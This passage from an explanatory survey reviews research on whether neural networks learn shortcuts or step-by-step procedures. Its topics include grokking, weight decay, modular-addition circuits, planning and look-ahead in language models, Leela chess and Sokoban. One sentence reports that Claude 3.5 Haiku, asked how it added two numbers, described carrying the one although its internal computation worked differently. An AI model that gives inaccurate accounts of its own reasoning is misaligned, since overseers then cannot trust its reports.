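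The number of layers each architecture needed suggests that they learned different procedures. ALBERT needed at least four layers to solve four clauses and at least six to get the fifth symbol nearly always right, which roughly fits a loop that handles one clause per layer. BERT could solve four clauses with two layers, too few for such a loop. Their attention patterns also differed. In ALBERT, the tokens of each clause attended mainly to the clause before it in the chain, while in BERT's later layers they attended mostly to a single token in the first clause. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove ALBERT runs a loop, because they did not intervene on the attention to see whether the answers depended on it.

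ALBERT also has far fewer weights to learn, which might push it towards a simpler solution. The researchers who devised LEGO had tested this by training a narrower BERT with about as many weights as ALBERT, and it did no better than chance even on the lengths it had trained on. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a narrower network also has less room to store intermediate results.

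BERT's shortcut also seemed to hinder later learning. Redman and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT on parts of a larger task and then gradually combined the parts. BERT ended up less accurate than when it trained on the whole task from the start, while ALBERT's accuracy was about the same either way.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) explains why separate layers are a problem for chains of facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a transformer first finds John Lennon in its early layers. Its later layers then need the fact that his spouse is Yoko Ono, but they can't use it if it is stored only in the early layers.

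In one experiment, networks learned 40,000 single facts. The two-step training questions combined only 95% of these facts, and the test questions combined the other 5%. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers failed the test completely. A network that ran the same four layers twice learned to answer the test questions, but only long after fitting its training data. The researchers could read the correct intermediate answer from the eight-layer network's activations, so it had completed the first lookup but failed at the second.

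*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness by removing particular facts from the second step of all training questions. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, although it had learned them as single facts and could use them in the first step. *Searching for Search* had argued that a transformer must learn a separate copy of a subroutine for each use. In these experiments the same was true of facts, and training made the second copy only if some training question required it.

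Sharing weights can also help with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained a network that ran its layers eight times on chains of up to 12 steps, adding longer chains gradually. When the network ran its layers more times at test time, it could follow chains of up to 19 steps. Running them too many times made its answers worse, which limits how far the method extends.

### What the loss scores

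A network can also write down an intermediate answer and read it back in, instead of running its layers again within one forward pass. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on multi-step questions, one on the answers alone and the other on written steps followed by the answer. As in Kohli's experiment, the test questions combined facts that the networks had seen only separately. The copy trained on written steps got 100% of the two-step questions right, compared with 0% for the copy trained on answers alone. This is probably because once the network has written "John Lennon", the name enters at the first layer again and can pass through the layers where the network usually looks up a spouse.

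Writing out the steps didn't help with every task. When the task was to find the one entity that matched two conditions, the network that wrote out its steps got 93% of them right on new entities but only 1% of the answers.

Scoring the steps can even make a task harder to learn if the steps come in the wrong order. Suppose five delivery routes leave Arden and never meet again, and one of them goes through Brill and Corby to Dunmore. A text lists the legs of all five routes in random order, and the network has to write out the route from Arden to Dunmore. Only the first town is hard, because the network has to trace the route back from Dunmore to choose Brill over the first towns on the other four routes. After that, it only needs to look up one leg at a time.

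Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed this task, called path-star, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. A network learning to predict Corby is therefore already given Brill and needs just one lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the lookup, only the first town still provides much of a training signal. That signal is all or nothing, because tracing the route back with one wrong leg still leads to the wrong town. With ten possible operations at each of four legs, only one of the 10,000 combinations works.

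The trained networks chose the first town at random, so with five routes they were right about a fifth of the time. When given a random first town, most networks followed that route almost perfectly, wherever it led. A pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention, failed in the same way. But even small networks trained from scratch could learn the task if they wrote the route backwards, starting from Dunmore. Hiding the correct earlier towns during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

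The lookup is right whenever the towns before it are right, so unlike counting town names, it doesn't fail on new routes. But it removes most of the training signal that could have taught the network to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same thing happens in more complex planning tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an earlier event.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) showed that the failure is less general than this suggests. Small transformers could learn the task with ordinary next-token training if Frydenlund randomly hid or replaced some of the earlier towns, or if the legs of each route appeared in order, even with legs of other routes in between. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because it includes no easier versions of itself. If the network has to name Corby without seeing Brill,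 it must trace the route back from Dunmore by one leg, which is part of finding Brill. This fits the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described for search. But Frydenlund's changes worked less well as the graphs got larger, so they don't show that ordinary training can teach planning on a large scale.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) offer an explanation for several of these results in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They argue that a language model learns to reason step by step when each token depends on only a few recent ones. A route written backwards has this property, and so does Lin's ordered arithmetic, where each step needs only the previous result. To test the idea, Nadgir and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences in which the last few tokens determined which tokens could come next. The networks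 could reproduce more than 95% of the possible sequences after seeing as few as one in 100 billion of them. But they needed many more examples when the researchers disguised the same underlying structure by swapping tokens according to their position.

They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations in writing. Models that often restated the current equation were more accurate and needed fewer examples, while models that never did so were no more accurate than models that answered without any steps. However, when the researchers inserted a random operation into the working, the models that restated the equation often were more likely to carry a mistake in the restated equation through to the answer.

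### Why small tasks can mislead

A network trained from scratch has to learn everything from one artificial task, including how to look up a name. Pretrained models have already learned much of this, which helped even in Lin's experiments. On five-step problems in random order, doubling the number of layers in the network trained from scratch didn't improve accuracy, but starting from a pretrained GPT-2 of that larger size did, as did adding more data.

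| Training | Three variables subtracted | Four variables subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2% | 2% |
| Larger pretrained GPT-2 | 35% | 8% |
| The same, with twice as many problems | 70% | 26% |
| The same, with 500,000 five-step problems | 81% | 44% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, and they saw a similar weakness in commercial models. Their conclusion is reasonable, since a network that followed the steps would do about equally well however many variables were subtracted. But chaining numbers can't produce 81% or 44% accuracy on these problems, so the larger networks must have learned at least part of a better procedure. The from-scratch result therefore exaggerates how persistent the shortcut is under training.

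Artificial tasks can also make reasoning look easier to learn than it is. Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic partly because it lacks shortcuts found in ordinary text, such as names that often appear together. Kohli and colleagues also constrained their artificial facts to rule out shortcuts in the longer chains. Someone training on ordinary text can't rule out shortcuts this way. Ye and colleagues offer their findings only as preliminary guidance, because large language models have much richer knowledge and probably combine it differently.

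Some results also depend on seemingly minor details of the training data. Lin and colleagues at first gave each arithmetic problem only one set of variable names, and the network failed on the same problems with different letters. Changing the training settings didn't help. When they gave each problem two sets of names, the network learned the ordered arithmetic perfectly.

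## Whether longer training replaces memorised answers with a procedure

Small networks sometimes memorise their training data and fail on new questions, then start to answer them correctly after hundreds of times as much training on the same data. Researchers call this grokking. It is the best-known evidence that training can replace a poor solution with a general one even though both fit the training data.

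Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect in small transformers learning arithmetic tables (*Grokking*, 2022). Their clearest case was division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It made almost no progress on the other half for 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of those entries right.

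The delay grew sharply as the training data shrank. On a table of rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point made the median delay 40–50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the delay five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and unseen entries rose together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of its table.

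### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network computes once it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The procedure it learned resembles adding hours on a clock face, where nine plus five is two.

The network first converts each number a into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is how many times the position goes round the circle as a runs through all 113 numbers. The network then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to get the position of their sum:

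cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score,

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One circle isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost one full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, and one that is wrong by 1 scores about −2.

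The network produces the same ten numbers for 60 + 90 and 100 + 50, a sine and a cosine for each circle, and the output layer computes the answer, 37, from them. A table would store the two sums as unrelated entries, but the network needs no new entry for an unseen pair. This makes the procedure a reasoning-based solution, though a very short one, because it combines two inputs only once.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the network. Keeping only the ten directions in the activations that carry these sines and cosines halved the loss, while removing just those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

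They also tracked how the procedure developed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit for adding on circles grew steadily, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only in the last phase, between pass 9,400 and about pass 14,000, as the memorised answers shrank and stopped interfering. So the sudden improvement came at the end of a long, gradual change that the usual accuracy curves don't show.

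Other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles that appear in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies the parts of the random starting weights that happen to be useful.

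### The cost of memorising

As Rohin Shah had pointed out in reply to Pope, the usual loss provides hardly any push towards a new circuit once the memorised answers are nearly right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the push comes from weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises

L(θ) = usual loss + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The usual loss rewards more confident answers, which take larger weights, while the penalty shrinks all the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with a small weight norm. If a network contains two circuits that both give the right answers, training can still lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and letting the other shrink.

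Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new example needs something extra in the weights. A general circuit already answers new examples correctly, so the weights it needs stay the same. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that to answer with a margin of 10, a general circuit needs squared weights totalling 100, while memorising needs 0.1 per example. With 500 examples, memorising needs 50, which is less than the general circuit needs. The two totals are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. With 3,000 examples, memorising needs 300, so if α is 0.001, switching to the general circuit cuts the penalty from 0.15 to 0.05. The usual loss at this margin is only about 0.00005, so nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the switch.

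Memorising still comes first if the general circuit is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where the strength of each circuit is the product of two numbers, so each number grows slowly while the other is small, which is a simple version of the reachability problem. The delay before generalisation disappeared when both circuits were learned equally quickly, and the general circuit never grew when it was less efficient than the memorising one.

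The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table until the networks generalised, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to near zero. This threshold didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts, since stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. The result is strong evidence for the theory. It also shows that training doesn't permanently favour general procedures, because here it replaced one with memorised answers once those incurred a smaller penalty.

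The main gap in the theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power's million-step run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay. In Nanda's experiments, however, networks without regularisation didn't grok.

The long delay also depends on the set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division, and how long they took to memorise the same number of random answers. For division modulo 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which by their estimate would fill a network of about 55,000 weights. Some networks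 somewhat larger than this generalised without any delay, even though they had room to memorise every answer. Larger networks memorise faster, and a delay appeared consistently only at around the size where memorising became faster than learning to divide. So training doesn't always find memorised answers first.

### Combining facts

Modular addition has a mathematical structure that most knowledge lacks. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for grokking in two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born. As in Kohli's experiment, the training questions combined 95% of 40,000 invented facts. An eight-layer transformer fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but could then answer at most 9.2% of new questions about the same facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them.

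Activation patching showed that the activation holding the answer to the first step (Michelle, in this example) at first had little effect on the output. Its effect grew considerably during grokking, as the later layers learned to use it to look up the second fact. So longer training replaced memorised answers with latent reasoning.

The speed of the change depended on the number of two-step questions per single fact, and hardly at all on the total amount of data. The amount each method has to store can explain this. With 7.2 questions per fact, a network that memorises has to store about 312,000 items (38,000 facts and 274,000 answers), while a network that chains the facts stores at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. With 18 questions per fact, memorising takes 722,000 items and chaining still takes at most 76,000. At that ratio, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before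 it had finished fitting the training data. Doubling the number of facts at the same ratio doubles the storage for both methods, so it doesn't change which one needs less.

However, the network never learned to combine the other 5% of the facts, even after 2 million steps, again because the later layers lack a copy of them. More training doesn't help, because a second copy of an unused fact would increase the weight norm without improving any training answer. The pressure towards efficiency therefore works against the more general solution. Ye and colleagues found that networks could use such facts in the first step after still more training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a recurrent style of training substantially reduces the failure in the second step.

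When Wang and colleagues asked the network to compare two people's ages instead, it did generalise to facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can find both ages at once in its early layers and compare them in later layers, using only one stored copy of each fact.

In a harder version, the training data left out some people's ages and only compared those people with others. Each test question compared two people whose ages were both missing, so answering meant finding two others who connected them. The network scored 99.3%, but it used the same circuit as before, because it had inferred most of the missing ages during training and stored them in its weights, so it didn't need to search for the connection at test time.

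### General strategies that fade

Longer training can also remove a general strategy. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could find a match and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights. Copying is more general because it also works with new labels.

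Singh and colleagues tested which strategy the networks used by giving the characters new labels at random. The ability to copy appeared early and then faded over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier research had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the decline. Singh and colleagues describe the fading as the opposite of grokking, but both may have the same explanation. Copying faded without a penalty on large weights, and a moderate penalty preserved it for as long as they trained. This suggests that copying needs a smaller weight norm than storing thousands of labels, although too strong a penalty made copying fade again.

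Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that replaces copying relies on both memory and context. Suppose that character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, but the test context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When asked to label an X, a network that copies from the context answers 25. The fully trained network answers 24, the label it memorised for X, but it can do so only if that label appears somewhere in the context.

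The two strategies share most of their second layer, and the network switches between them by changing the first. The shared layer helps to explain why the network learns copying at all. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that allowed only copying, it struggled to learn the strategy, but it learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. A general strategy can therefore depend on parts that training builds for a less general one.

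In the original data, the network has to match two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than recognising a character it has already learned. Copying persisted when the matching images were made identical. So copying did not last on the original data because it was slightly worse at the training task, and training did not reward its ability to handle new labels.

### Language-model pretraining

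Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset hundreds or thousands of times, whereas language models usually see most of their training text about once. Language models also can't memorise all of that text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 29 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters. A trillion tokens with just one bit of new information each would contain about 35 times that much. In their experiments, models memorised until they reached capacity and began to generalise when the dataset exceeded it. The researchers also call this grokking, but it comes from adding data, not from training longer on the same data.

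Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They conclude that it doesn't show grokking in the original sense, where accuracy on most test questions leaps at once after a delay. They grouped training texts by when the loss on them settled, paired each group with similar test questions, and found that accuracy on those questions rose later. This is weak evidence that a procedure replaced memorised answers. A model can have a low loss on text it has seen once, or not yet seen, without having memorised it. The analysis also concentrated on test questions that the model answered correctly by the end, which guarantees some rise in accuracy.

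*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models switched suddenly back and forth between relying on familiar patterns and generalising throughout pretraining, rather than progressing steadily from memorising to generalising. This happened even while their loss and benchmark scores looked stable, and some intermediate checkpoints generalised better than the final one. The paper explains that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned early, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevail. Long training also doesn't guarantee even a short chain of reasoning within a forward pass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question after training on a trillion tokens.

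### When the alternative is a shortcut

Grokking is good evidence that training can replace memorised answers with a procedure, at least in small networks that see the same data many times. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a shortcut can need as small a weight norm as a general procedure. Counting town names needs the same norm for a thousand delivery texts as for a million. If counting always gives the right answer and needs a smaller norm than following the van, weight decay favours counting however much data there is.

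Exceptions change this, as in Marty and colleagues' compression argument, because the network has to memorise them. To extend the illustration of critical dataset size, suppose that counting has a complexity of 20, following the van has a complexity of 100, and each memorised exception adds 0.1. Following the van then has the lower total complexity at the dataset sizes below.

| Texts on which counting fails | Critical dataset size |
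|---|---|
| 5% | 16,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 |
| None | No such size |

This fits the earlier contrast between the classifiers with banded inputs, which kept using the easy cue, and Qiu's networks, which had too many exceptions to memorise and moved on to the harder calculation. But greater efficiency only determines which solution training would favour if it found both. The transformers that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch on shuffled arithmetic never found a procedure that worked.

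## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have also examined the internals of networks trained for practical use or to win games. Nobody designed their training data to separate shortcuts from reasoning, so researchers have to guess which procedure a network runs and test the guess with probes and activation patching. Some studies found collections of rules of thumb, others found step-by-step computation, and several found both in the same network.

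### How language models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models without special training in arithmetic complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where the middle and late layers produce the answer. When they replaced all activity outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance.

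They then examined single neurons, the smallest units of a layer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers, and most of them respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

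Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 130 to 160, and a third favours results ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons for several patterns that fit the same prompt. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

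Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, explain the same ability differently, although two of their three models were the same. They found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 6 and 36 share a point, so the circle records the last digit. The models seem to add by rotating these circles, much as the small networks that learned modular addition did.

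To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for a number with one computed from the line and circles alone. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this restored 86% of the real activation's effect on the right answer's score. A polynomial with the same number of terms restored only 37%. Formulas based on the circles also reproduced about 75% of the performance of the important neurons. However, the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines two numbers into their sum, and they note that the models may use this method alongside others.

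The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 will respond to all sums with a particular last digit, and one that reads the circle of 100 will respond to a broad range of sums. Each looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but the code they share looks more like an algorithm. However, the circles captured less of the models' behaviour in multiplication and division, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied.

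These rules also differ from shortcuts such as counting town names because they are sound. For example, the last digit of a sum always depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The errors come from how the model combines the rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts the model got wrong matched more rules on average than prompts it got right, but that the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

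Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another looks up that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

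The lookup for 6 and 9 also operates in text that contains no sum. Haiku uses it to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before its first volume (1959) ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this lookup with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Pope's argument predicts this kind of component, since many different training texts would have strengthened it. But the researchers studied only the finished model, so they can't confirm that the lookup arose this way.

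### Two facts in a row

To trace such paths, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable imitation of Haiku. It replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers use the imitation to form hypotheses about which features influence which others on a given prompt, then test these hypotheses by strengthening or weakening those features in Haiku itself.

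Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example of reasoning is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Judging by the imitation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas. But they also found a shortcut for the same prompt, by which Dallas contributes to the answer without going through Texas.

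A successful swap shows that the model uses a computation on that prompt, but not how often it uses it in general. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction doesn't measure how often Haiku reasons, because Haiku may take similar steps on the other prompts that the method can't detect, or do something else entirely.

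Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined many more questions: 1,214 that required chaining two to four facts. Llama3-8B answered all of them correctly and could also recall each separate fact. To read an activation, the researchers inserted it into another prompt and had the model describe it in words. If the model handled one fact after another, the first intermediate answer should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. The table shows the average layer at which each first became readable. The researchers looked for the first intermediate answer at the name the question starts from, and for the final answer at the last token.

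| Facts in the chain | First intermediate answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

When a question requires two facts, the intermediate answer appears before the final one, as expected, but when it requires four, the final answer appears first. In GPT-J, however, the first intermediate answer came before the final one on average, even in chains of four. *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that the wording of a question makes a model recall many likely facts at once, including possible final answers, and that later layers select among them. For instance, a question that asks for an official language might make a model recall English before it has identified the country.

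To test whether the models use the information that can be read from their activations, the researchers also corrupted activations in the early layers and measured how much less likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, corrupting the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the starting name, especially in longer chains. In Llama3-8B, it did much less damage. So in Llama3-8B, where the average order reversed, the early answer seems to have mattered less than information about the starting name. The result is good evidence against the idea that models work through the facts in strict order, one per group of layers, but it doesn't show that Llama3-8B skips the steps.

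The GPT-2 that Yao and colleagues trained on facts about invented people found the people in each chain in order, layer by layer. But invented facts give a network far fewer popular answers to guess than ordinary text does, which limits what we can infer from small networks like this one.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme in advance, rather than looking for one only when it reaches the end of the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made Haiku write a line leading to "habit" instead, with different words in the middle.

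The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their features don't cover every word or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that ordinary next-token training would not teach models to plan a text around its ending. The language model Haiku is a counterexample on a very small scale, although companies usually also train such models in other ways, which may contribute to the planning.

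Open models seem to plan less. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, which took the rhyme from the last word of the first line while writing the second line.

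Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. A model counts as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. In one test, models completed the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which requires "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest models always wrote "a".

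Switching off the features for the word planned after the article made models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying those features fivefold made models much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, a model can usually predict it correctly without representing the word that follows. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely adapted the rest of the line to it.

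*What's the plan?* (2026) is more favourable, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The results may differ because the two studies define a plan differently. Ma and Rui asked whether information at the line break controls the rhyme, but a model can also prepare for a rhyme using information kept at the earlier word.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

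Games let researchers check a network's reasoning against an independent standard. In chess, for example, a program can work out which future moves the network should consider. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a network with a hand-written search program. They used only the network, which picks a move in a single forward pass. The 15-layer network still plays at a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

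The researchers chose puzzles with one winning line of at least three moves: Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. Leela handles each square of the board roughly as a language model handles a token, so they could replace the activation for a single square with one from a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. If Leela evaluated only the current position, the square where the third move lands should matter no more than most others. But replacing that square's activation in a middle layer reduced the right first move's chances by as much as a fall from 50% to 13%. The largest average effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, was equal to a fall from 50% to 37%.

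Leela also has attention heads that follow the movements of particular pieces, such as knights. Blocking these heads from passing on information about where the piece would stand after the third move made Leela less likely to choose the correct move. In 60% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall in that move's probability from 50% to 18%. A probe trained on Leela predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

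These percentages apply only to positions that were likely to need look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They also tested only one line of play, so they didn't establish that Leela compares alternatives, which inner search requires. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though how it does so varies greatly between positions.

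The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network with an existing design that runs the same layers three times before each move. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Probes on the activations for each square could still predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Across the board, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

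To test whether the network follows these routes, the researchers designed 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes. They changed the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never take and the long route as its next step. The network then solved the level using the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of a similar size succeeded in about 30%. In another 200 levels, they made the network push a box along a longer route in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random changes.

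The network also appears to improve its plans before acting. When the researchers made it wait for five moves, its planned routes became more accurate while it computed. In individual levels, it extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and abandoned some that proved blocked. This looks much more like inner search than the look-ahead found in chess does, although the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from such examples.

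### Two procedures in one network

Haiku's answer about Dallas came partly from two-step reasoning and partly from a shortcut, and both led to Austin. When two procedures disagree, the one that works through the problem doesn't always determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the chess network Leela. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move.

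To check whether the earlier layers had found the move by luck, the researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these puzzles. They found much the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The late layers increasingly shifted the network's choices towards safe moves. Many of the overruled moves were sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece to gain an advantage later. When the researchers adjusted the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

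But the preference for safety is probably useful in ordinary games, because most chess positions don't call for a sacrifice. With the same adjustment, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

Training on the overruled puzzles would have discouraged this caution, because Leela's network learns to imitate the moves that its search program favours. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its weight on average. But such positions probably never came up in training. This resembles a network that can follow the van but still counts town names because the two methods almost never gave different answers in training.

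Mixtures like this make it harder to interpret a wrong answer. Leela's look-ahead found the solution to these puzzles, but another part of the network overrode it. A researcher who saw only Leela's moves might conclude that it can't look far enough ahead to solve them. Finding a reasoning circuit inside a network also doesn't guarantee that the circuit will determine the network's answers, even on problems the circuit can solve.

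### How these procedures develop

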